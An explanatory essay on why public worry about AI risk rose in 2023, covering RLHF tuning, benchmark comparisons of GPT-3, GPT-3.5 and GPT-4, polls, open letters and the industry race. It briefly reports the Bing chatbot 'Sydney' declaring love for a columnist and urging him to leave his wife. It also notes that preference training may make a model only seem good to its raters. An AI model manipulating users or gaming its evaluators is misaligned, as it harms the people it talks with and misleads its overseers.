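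However, the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers rewarded behaviour that puts people at ease, such as being helpful and truthful and not pretending to be something it wasn't. They ranked the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI" so highly that it became a habit. A machine that keeps reminding users what it is and declines dangerous requests does not resemble the killer robots of films. Many people now find chatbots comforting. The Cybernetic Forests essay cites a survey in which 25% of users said that their chatbot "cheers them up".

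The untuned GPT-3 was, if anything, more disturbing to read than the tuned models that came later. When Woolf had it imitate a provocative Twitter account, it produced racist and sexist text that took him "enormous amounts of time" to clean up. If unpleasant behaviour made people fear AI, users in 2020 would have had more reason to be afraid than users in 2023.

An assistant's good manners may not be a sound reason for reassurance. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their training method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT had become wordy partly because its trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. A system trained to please its judges may be good or may only seem good to them, and a safety researcher could find that more worrying than a base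 model with no such training. Most new users would have known none of this and noticed only that the program was polite and useful.

The models' competence seems more likely than their politeness to have worried people in 2023, but the evidence is limited. Regular users were less pessimistic in YouGov's 2025 survey, which fits the idea that a helpful assistant reassures people but does not establish it. We lack a survey that asked the same people about catastrophic risk before and after they first tried a tuned model.

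Gwern Branwen and Andy Jones were alarmed by the rate of improvement, which they could see without an assistant. Most people don't read scaling curves, and a chatbot that answered their own questions may have been the first sign of that improvement they could judge for themselves.

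## Was it because GPT-3 was much less capable than GPT-4?

GPT-4 was far more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020, and several scientists who began warning about AI in 2023 cited what the newer models could do. The gap in capability may well explain why experts became worried. This gap is harder to connect with the public's own experience, because most ChatGPT users in the spring of 2023 had the free version, which did not run on GPT-4.

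### How far apart were the models?

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 but published no matching scores for GPT-3, so comparing all three means combining results from different researchers.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Bar exam, multiple-choice part | No comparable score | 45.1% or 50.3% | 75.7% |
| Bar exam, whole test (out of 400) | No comparable score | 213 | 298 |
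| Length of software task completed half the time | 9 seconds | 36 seconds | 3.5 or 5.4 minutes |

Newer models have far surpassed these scores. On the last test, METR, a research institute in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) at 320 minutes (METR, 2026).

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), a few months after GPT-3 appeared. It has nearly 16,000 questions, each with four possible answers, on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Guessing gives 25%, and the researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. GPT-3 therefore covered 29% of the distance from guessing to expert level:

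(43.9 − 25) / (89.8 − 25) ≈ 0.29

The same calculation gives 69% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4. By this measure, more of the improvement came before GPT-4 than with it. But the share of wrong answers fell by about half with each new model, from 56% to 30% to 14%.

GPT-3's results were also uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It could recite the order of operations in arithmetic, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Yet overall it did better than the non-specialists whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online, who averaged 34.5%. So by September 2020 there was evidence that a language model could beat ordinary people on a broad academic test, but hardly anyone outside the field seems to have been troubled by it.

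The MMLU scores are only roughly comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to five worked examples before each question (without them, it scored about 37.7%), and OpenAI gave the later models five. But the questions came from free online sources, and Hendrycks and colleagues then published the test, so later models may have seen some of the answers in training. GPT-3 may also have done worse partly because it had not been fine-tuned to answer questions. UnifiedQA, a smaller model that had been, scored 48.9%. However, OpenAI found that, for GPT-4 at least, assistant-style fine-tuning did not improve exam results, and attributed the model's abilities mainly to the original training on text.

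### The bar exam

GPT-4's most famous result was on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* put the model's score on a simulated exam at around the top 10% of test takers, compared with around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5.

There is no comparable result for GPT-3, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing on law. In one question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning him to keep out and is injured by explosives the owner buried in the driveway. The task is to determine whether he can recover damages, and why.

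GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that it answered 50.3% correctly with the best prompt and settings the researchers could find. A table in *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) gives GPT-3.5 only 45.1% on the same part of the exam, which suggests how much the prompt or the version of the model can matter. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* predicted that a language model would pass the multiple-choice part "in the near future", and GPT-4 did so within three months.

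The claim about the top 10% was misleading, though. It seems to have been based on a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a reanalysis by Martínez placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people who took the exam in July. Among qualified lawyers, it was at the 45th percentile overall and only the 15th on the written parts.

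The dispute is about how good the human test-takers were. A score of 298 would still have been a comfortable pass, and GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5. But someone who read in March 2023 that a computer had beaten nine out of ten would-be lawyers got an exaggerated idea of what it could do, and may have worried more as a result.

### How long a task could each model do?

METR's estimates measure something closer to useful work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. They had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted this formula to each model's results:

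P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the probability is 50%, so h, the model's "time horizon", is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time.

GPT-3's horizon of 9 seconds is enough for a question such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-4, with a horizon of several minutes, could sometimes finish a small task with more than one step, though it was still unreliable. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a later version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work.

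GPT-4's horizon was 23 to 36 times as long as GPT-3's, depending on the estimate. METR revised its tasks in 2026 and lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, but did not retest GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. For those two models, Kwa and colleagues had tested replacements that OpenAI described as equivalent, because OpenAI no longer offered the original versions. They also had few tasks that take a person between 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds is particularly uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that a curve of success rates at every task length is a more complete summary than a single number.

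Despite these problems, the tests consistently show that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3. They also show that GPT-3.5 was well ahead of GPT-3, yet its release to developers in March 2022 did not set off a surge of concern.

### Would a user have noticed?

A large difference on tests can be hard to notice in a chat. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be "subtle" in casual conversation and became clear only on more complex tasks. According to the GPT-4 technical report, raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that people had submitted to ChatGPT and the API.

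That is a smaller margin than InstructGPT's 85% over the untuned GPT-3. By the reward model's formula, it is a score gap of 0.86, about half of InstructGPT's. The raters and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people asking everyday questions would notice whether a model answered them at all more readily than they would notice GPT-4's extra ability.

Harder requests showed the difference better. Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, describes OpenAI researchers asking GPT-4 to summarise an article using only words that begin with G, which it did fairly coherently. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that GPT-3.5 would have started using other words. The researchers also gave GPT-4 part of the US tax code and asked it to work out what a couple owed. It produced a plausible figure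 in about a second, though Kahn did not have time to check it. Most people don't test a chatbot this way, and may have learned more about GPT-4's abilities from the news than they would have from using it.

### Who used GPT-4 in the spring of 2023?

| Product | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Anyone with a free account |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-4, with a limit on use | Subscribers, for $20 a month |
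| OpenAI's API | GPT-4 | Developers admitted from a waitlist |
| Bing's chatbot | An early version of GPT-4 | Testers from a waitlist, then from 4 May anyone with a Microsoft account |

OpenAI expected to be so short of computing power that it limited how much even paying subscribers could use GPT-4, and said only that it hoped to offer some free use later. Bing's chatbot was probably the most common way to use GPT-4 without paying. Microsoft opened it to testers on 7 February 2023 and said in March that millions of people were using the preview. Microsoft did not confirm that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until 14 March, so anyone who tried it before then was using GPT-4 without being told.

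Bing also provided one of the clearest cases of someone becoming alarmed by using a chatbot. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote in February that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later he described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He wrote that he was "deeply unsettled, even frightened", and that he now worried less about factual mistakes than about such systems persuading people to do harmful things. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five replies.

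Greater capability cannot be the whole reason Roose became frightened, because he had already been using the same product before the long conversation in which it behaved strangely. GPT-4's fluency may have made the behaviour more disturbing, but a weaker model that declared its love for a columnist might also have made the news. His experience particularly supports the idea that hands-on use spread concern through influential people, because he tried a chatbot, changed his mind and told a very large audience.

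Direct use of GPT-4 is a poor explanation for the rise in concern among the general public. The 14-point rise in Pew's measure represents a net increase of about 36 million concerned American adults. Microsoft's millions of testers were spread around the world, and many of them presumably used Bing to look things up and did not become frightened. Most of the Americans whose opinion changed had probably never knowingly used GPT-4.

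A defender of the hands-on-experience explanation could reply that people did not need to use GPT-4. Someone who had used free ChatGPT for a few months knew roughly what GPT-3.5 could do, so she could picture what it meant when she read that its successor had gone from the bottom of the bar exam to the top. In 2020, most readers who heard that GPT-3 was far better than GPT-2 had tried neither. This reply is plausible, but it makes hands-on use only half of the explanation, since people also had to hear about GPT-4 from somebody else. It also implies that ChatGPT users should have become worried faster than non-users in the spring of 2023. The polls do not report use in enough detail to check this.

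### Three scientists who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter all knew about large language models before ChatGPT and became publicly alarmed in 2023. Their explanations help show whether they became alarmed because the newer models were more capable.

Hinton called GPT-3's performance "spectacular" in his joke about 4.398 trillion parameters, and extrapolated it into the future without suggesting any danger. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI would not be smarter than people for 30 to 50 years or even longer, but that he no longer thought so. He advised comparing AI five years earlier with AI now: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That’s scary."

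He told MIT Technology Review that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a digital model can also share what each of them learns, which people cannot do. He has separately mentioned PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. Google described PaLM in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, and few people outside the company could use it at the time.

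So Hinton credits both the systems and an argument about digital minds. Parts of that argument were available in 2020. He was impressed partly by how quickly language models could pick up a new task from a few examples, which was the main finding of the GPT-3 paper. In 2020, though, he could still think the models were decades away from rivalling people.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, credits ChatGPT with changing his mind about AI risk. He had heard the arguments about losing control of AI for years, but had thought human-level AI too distant for them to be urgent. He wrote on his blog that he began, as many researchers did, by looking for ChatGPT's mistakes, and only accepted over the following months how well it had mastered language. In April 2023, explaining why he had signed an open letter about systems more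 powerful than GPT-4, he wrote of an unexpected acceleration and said that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might be only years or decades away.

Of the three accounts, Bengio's best supports the hands-on-experience explanation, because he says that using ChatGPT affected him. But ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when he first tried it, so he did not need GPT-4 to start worrying. Unlike most users, he also already knew the arguments about catastrophic risk. In another post he asked why he had not taken them seriously earlier, and suggested that researchers avoid thinking about the harm their work might do because they want to feel good about it. If he is right, the evidence may have been strong enough some time before he accepted it.

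Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the only one of the three who published a detailed criticism of GPT-3. In The Economist in June 2022, he described asking it, with a colleague, nonsensical questions such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

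A year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse people soon. He described programs reaching goals that had once seemed unreachable, faster and faster, from beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov to playing Go, translating between languages, answering difficult questions and writing poetry. The speed distressed him, and he said it had caught him completely off guard. He did not attribute his change of view to one system.

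His change of mind was less sudden than it looks. His former student, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, has written that he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified of AI, largely because it might show that human creativity was shallower than he had believed. GPT-3's mistakes may have reassured him for a while. Even while he feared where AI was heading, he remained critical of the new models' writing. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he compared an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice with his own account of the same subject, and found GPT-4's version hollow.

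Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all said that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. That fits the capability explanation, since GPT-3 had not persuaded any of them to issue warnings. But people don't always remember accurately why they changed their minds, and these three are well known partly because they changed theirs. LeCun had the same scientific background and could see the same systems, but was not persuaded that they threatened humanity. So even among experts, better models caused alarm only in those willing to believe that a more intelligent AI would be dangerous.

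### What people wrote online when GPT-4 came out

If GPT-4 itself frightened people, online discussion should have become more fearful after its release on 14 March 2023. Two studies covered that period, and neither provides much evidence that it did.

Qi and colleagues collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 Reddit communities, posted between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. They found a large increase in discussion in April, which they said coincided with the "presumed release of GPT-4", but GPT-4 came out in mid-March. The increase may have been a delayed reaction to GPT-4, since many users had to wait for access, or a reaction to something that happened later.

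The most common topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments, or about 4% of the total. Job automation had 581. Extinction was not among the ten largest topics, although it may have come up within other topics. Comments about consciousness and about jobs were more often negative than positive. Comments about GPT models and their uses were more often positive, as were those that discussed GPT models together with human-level AI.

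Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT's underlying model to classify the comments as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched those of two human readers only moderately well on a sample of 200. A fifth of the comments came from r/singularity, a community that discusses the arrival of superhuman AI, so they are weak evidence of what people who had just discovered the subject thought.

*Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied 145,219 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from before and after GPT-4's release. The number of posts per day rose from about 860 before the release to about 1,070 after it. However, the researchers added two search terms about Microsoft products for the second period, and without those the second figure is about 1,010.

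Most of the posts were neutral in both periods. Opinion became more positive after GPT-4 came out, the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability caused more concern. This may be partly because an early controversy about cheating had died down, as posts about it fell from about 15 a day to fewer than 3. The researchers searched mainly for posts about education and about people working with AI, so they could easily have missed fear of catastrophe. Access to ChatGPT was also restricted in China, and many posters had probably only read about it or watched videos.

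Even a clear rise in fear after GPT-4's release on 14 March could have had other causes. Within about three weeks, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the US and UK, OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other services, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and the open letter appeared. A count of posts by month can't separate GPT-4's effect from theirs. A better test would compare people who got access to GPT-4 in March with people still on the waitlist, since both groups saw the same news.

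### Was it the level or the speed?

GPT-4 could have worried people because of its capabilities or because it arrived only 15 weeks after ChatGPT. These explanations are easy to confuse, but METR's estimates roughly show how fast the models were improving. The last row shows how the same progress would look to someone who first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT.

| From | To | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Time per doubling |
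|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 15 months | 4.5 times | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | 22 months | 4 times | 11 months |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 12 months | 6 to 9 times | 4 to 5 months |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 15 weeks | 6 to 9 times | 5 to 6 weeks |

Nobody had these estimates in 2023, and the early ones are too uncertain to show that progress slowed after GPT-3 and then sped up. The difference between the last two rows is more reliable because it depends only on the dates. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3.5 to developers for months before it built ChatGPT. It also spent six months fine-tuning and testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so the base model must have existed by about September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. As a result, about a year of progress seemed to most people to happen in one winter.

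Hinton and Bengio knew the research had taken longer than that, but were still surprised. The apparent speed of OpenAI's releases probably mattered less to them than the comparison with their own forecasts that human-level AI was decades away.

Rapid improvement alone would not have set off a surge of concern, because GPT-3 was also a rapid improvement. On METR's figures, the time horizon grew by about the same factor between GPT-2 and GPT-3 as it did in the longer period between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The rate of improvement alarmed Gwern Branwen in 2020. But the horizon had only gone from 2 seconds to 9, and a model that could do 9 seconds of work did not threaten anyone's job, let alone their life. People notice the same rate of improvement much more when it starts from a chatbot that can already write a decent essay.

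GPT-4 can't explain all of the public's fear, because Monmouth finished its poll in January 2023, before the model's release in March. YouGov's April poll found a smaller share of Americans worried about extinction than Monmouth had. The two polls' questions were too different to show that worry fell, but there is no sign that it jumped further after GPT-4's release.

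## Did public warnings and the news of the day matter more than use?

Some people attribute the 2023 surge of concern to warnings and news coverage rather than to people's use of AI, but the timing only partly fits. They argue that most people became concerned because famous scientists, executives and newspapers told them AI was dangerous, and that GPT-3 caused no surge because hardly anyone with a large audience was saying so in 2020. But many Americans were already worried about extinction before the best-known warnings of 2023, and the share who were concerned did not rise after the last of them.

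Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues for a version of this view, attributing the alarm largely to two overlapping movements: rationality, which grew up around LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct money to wherever it will do the most good. Their donors funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and journalists quoted those organisations without explaining who was behind them. Frightening stories were also popular. A Guardian journalist said his paper's article on AI's worst outcomes had five times as many readers as its article on the best ones.

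Much of this was equally true in 2020. People have always liked bad news, and LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were well established before GPT-3. The movements did have more money by 2023, because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, received a cryptocurrency donation worth over half a billion dollars in 2021. But publishing an open letter doesn't require that much money. The movements may explain where many of the arguments came from, but not why newspapers became interested in them in 2023.

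### Four warnings in nine weeks

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and made public a week later, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced that Bengio had signed too. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

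The letter was only partly about catastrophe. Two of its four main questions were about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two were about building nonhuman minds that might replace us and risking "loss of control of our civilization."

Geoffrey Hinton's warning followed on 1 May. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that Hinton had not signed the letter because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there. The next day, the Associated Press's *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and named Musk, Henry Kissinger and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Their points differed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Chomsky had complained in the New York Times about "hyperbolic headlines" on AI.

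On 16 May, Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how easily discussion of extinction could shift to jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. When Blumenthal asked about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

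He did not mention extinction in that answer. The opening statements were mostly about disinformation, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, although Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. A viewer could have become worried about AI without hearing much about how it might kill everyone.

The one-sentence statement on extinction, published on 30 May, left no such doubt. It said that reducing that risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that people could struggle to voice concerns about the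 most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to help. Some signatories had presumably been worried for a while before they said so, and each warning may have made the next one easier.

### Did concern rise after the warnings?

Pew's measure of general concern was flat about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch but had risen 14 points by the following August. Several polls on extinction were taken between those dates or soon after, including YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The table lists the polls alongside the warnings.

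| Date | Warning or release | Poll result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2022 | | 38% more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) |
| 26–30 January 2023 | | 55% worried that AI could threaten human existence (Monmouth University) |
| 14 March | GPT-4 | |
| 29 March | Letter calling for a pause | |
| 3 April | | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
| 1 May | Hinton's warning | |
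| 16 May | Senate hearing | |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction | |
| 31 July–6 August | | 52% more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) |
| 20 November | | 43% concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |

The delay in Pew's figures shows that the release of ChatGPT and the first excitement about it were not enough to raise concern. We would expect this delay if the warnings were responsible, but also if use was, because few Americans had tried ChatGPT by mid-December. GPT-4 also came out between Pew's two surveys, so the two figures are not enough to separate the effects of the warnings, use and GPT-4.

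Press coverage also increased during that gap, before the letter. The Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage of ChatGPT picked up in January and February, when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and Google announced a rival called Bard. At about the same time, television stations began to run stories about chatbots almost daily. Press coverage and warnings from prominent scientists are therefore separate explanations for people's worry, and the coverage could have begun to have an effect about two months before the warnings.

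The polls on extinction are more informative. Monmouth University found 55% of Americans worried in January, two months before the letter. YouGov polled in April, after the letter but before the three warnings in May, and again in November. The share who were "very concerned" went from 19% to 18%, and "somewhat concerned" from 27% to 25%. Sampling error on the total is at least 2.3 points, so the apparent fall may not be real. But if Hinton's warning, the hearing and the statement had caused a large and lasting rise in the number of people concerned, the November figure should have been higher than April's.

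This argument does not rule out the letter's influence, because YouGov asked its April question five days after the letter appeared, and some of the 46% may have become concerned that week. The May warnings could also have caused a brief scare that had passed by November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll dated 16 May, 61% of 4,415 American adults thought AI could threaten civilisation, but the question differed from YouGov's, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a scare. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement two weeks later, it presented the public as already worried, citing a 61% figure, apparently from this poll, and saying that the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment".

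Many people agreed with the warnings without worrying much day to day. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation associated with effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. When asked about AI specifically, 9% thought it was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

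The letter's famous signatories may not have added much even to public support for a pause. When YouGov asked in early April about a six-month pause, in a question that mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears of "profound risks", 69% were in favour. YouGov then tested three wordings, and Rethink Priorities reports that support was between 58% and 61% for all of them, although only one referred to more than 1,000 leaders. Reminding respondents of who had signed the letter made little difference, but this doesn't measure the letter's full effect, because many of them had presumably heard of it already.

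Earlier warnings had also come from very famous people. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, a few months before Monmouth's 2015 poll found 44% of Americans worried about extinction. It is hard to know how much their warnings affected that figure, since films had shown AI threatening humanity for decades.

### How much of the rise could users account for?

Pew also found that 14% of Americans had used ChatGPT by March 2023, according to infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT, But Few Have Tried* (2023). Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* puts the figure at 18% in the week of 17 July, shortly before Pew measured the 14-point rise in concern.

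To find the most that users could have contributed, suppose that 38% of them were already more concerned than excited in December, like the population as a whole, and that every other user became so by August:

0.18 × (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.11

That gives 11 points of the 14, but only if ChatGPT worried every single person who tried it. A more realistic estimate gives users the same rise in concern as people who had heard a lot about AI, from 31% to 47%:

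0.18 × (0.47 − 0.31) ≈ 0.03

On this estimate, using ChatGPT explains only 3 points, or about a fifth of the rise, even if it caused all of its users' added concern. The other 11 points came from people who had never tried it. Some of them may have used Bing or another chatbot, but even if a quarter of adults had used any chatbot, the same calculation gives only 4 points.

Older Americans are the clearest example of people who were concerned about AI without having used ChatGPT. Among people aged 65 and over who had heard of ChatGPT, 5% had used it, compared with about 40% of those under 30. The older group was the most concerned about AI, but few of them can have become concerned by using ChatGPT.

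Polls disagree about whether younger or older people worry more about AI causing extinction. Monmouth University found more worry among people aged 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%). A few months later YouGov found the opposite, with 62% of adults under 30 concerned and only 29% of those 65 and older. Rethink Priorities also found that older people were less likely to expect AI to cause extinction. If YouGov is right, the age group that used ChatGPT most was also the most concerned about extinction, as we would expect if hands-on experience raised concern. But Monmouth interviewed people by telephone and the other two surveyed them online, so the difference may come from how the pollsters reached people.

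These calculations count against the personal version of the explanation but not against the mass-use version, because someone who has never used ChatGPT can still hear about it from a grandson who has.

Pew Research Center's surveys show that concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, although the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled, to 34%, by early 2025. Concern also didn't fall when talk about AI meanwhile shifted from threat to opportunity, as Freethink reports. Perhaps people form an opinion when they first pay attention to AI and then mostly keep it.

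Young adults are an exception. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They were judging harm in general, and their answers show that opinion among the heaviest users could still change long after the warnings of 2023.

### What else was in the news in 2020?

GPT-3 became popular in July 2020, during the pandemic and a few months before a US presidential election. The public may have had no attention to spare. People afraid of catching the virus or losing their jobs may not have wanted to read about what a language model might become.

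The evidence for this is thin. The count by Vicsek and colleagues shows fewer articles about AI in three American newspapers after 2019, as we would expect if the pandemic had taken their place. But a yearly total can't show what editors would have printed without the pandemic, and the number did not surge again until 2023, long after the pandemic had stopped occupying most readers' attention. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but the university's summary doesn't say when those comparisons became common.

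The pandemic could also have raised concern about AI, because it showed people that experts could warn of a global disaster and turn out to be right. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used it to argue for preparing for AI in time, saying that pandemics had not been "on the public’s radar before COVID-19". GPT-3 also got plenty of attention on Twitter while much of the world was stuck at home. The idea that the pandemic displaced concern about AI is therefore a conjecture, plausible for the summer of 2020 but not for the year of open sign-up that began in November 2021.

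People who did follow AI in 2020 were often arguing about bias and misinformation. The best-known dispute concerned a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Google's AI ethics co-lead Timnit Gebru, and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* criticised large language models because training them uses energy, they absorb prejudices from the internet, and readers easily mistake their fluent text for understanding. The paper used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to probability without any idea of what they mean. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a conflict over the paper. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

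This dispute cannot have distracted people from GPT-3 in July, because it broke out five months later. It may have influenced how journalists wrote about language models afterwards. People who think of a model as a parrot may worry about what it repeats, but are unlikely to worry that it will take over. However, anyone convinced by Gebru and her co-authors already had a reason to distrust the companies building these models, and therefore to take other warnings about them seriously.

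By 2023, people were talking about bias and extinction at the same time. The letter's first reference for the "profound risks" of AI was the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, although its authors publicly criticised the letter soon after it appeared. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the Senate subcommittee that bias, misinformation and misuse were "the right questions". Fear of extinction therefore spread while the older worries remained, which makes it less likely that those worries held it back in 2020.

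### The race between companies

In 2020 no other company was visibly trying to catch up with GPT-3, although Andy Jones had expected a race. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but most people would have had no reason to notice.

The race among AI companies was obvious in early 2023. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January and launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard. Marcus told the senators that this "epic battle of search engines" had forced Google's parent company to rush out products and pay less attention to safety. The institute's letter described "an out-of-control race", and Metz introduced Hinton as the latest critic to say that AI companies were "racing toward danger".

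A race between AI companies is a good reason to worry for someone who already thinks AI could be dangerous, because a company that stops to check its model may lose customers to one that does not. The race also gave campaigners something to ask for, a pause by the companies in it. In 2020, a letter demanding a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-3 would have been aimed mainly at one company, which was still deciding who could use its model. The race also gave reporters a contest to follow and a new product to write about every few weeks.

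The race alone probably did not frighten many people. Companies also compete fiercely over phones and streaming services, and hardly anyone fears for humanity because of it. The race also depended on use. Google already had chatbots, and it hurried to release one after millions of people had taken up ChatGPT. If use caused the race and the race caused the warnings, part of the warnings' apparent effect should count towards the mass-use version of the hands-on-experience explanation.

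### Did the warnings themselves depend on use?

A defender of the hands-on-experience explanation can argue that nobody would have given these warnings, or listened to them, without ChatGPT. Bengio, for example, signed both the letter and the statement after using ChatGPT. The letter's claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" also rested on two papers about GPT-4, one of which reported experiments that Microsoft researchers had done with an early version of the model.

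But many of the others had been warning about AI for years. The letter cites four books on the subject that were in print by the end of 2020, including Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Fortune noted that Max Tegmark, who wrote another of the four, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The line that Blumenthal read out to Altman dates from 2015. Hands-on use therefore explains why Bengio joined them, but not why they were already worried. The main change for them in 2023 was that many more people were interested.

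The senators are an example of that audience. Hawley said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal opened the hearing with a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT, and said the idea of the same software endorsing Vladimir Putin was "more than a little scary". Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it and got four arguments for and four against. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI's API had been open to anybody in a supported country for 18 months. The senators could have held a hearing about GPT-3, and experts on AI risk would have been glad to testify, but there was no public excitement to make the senators want one.

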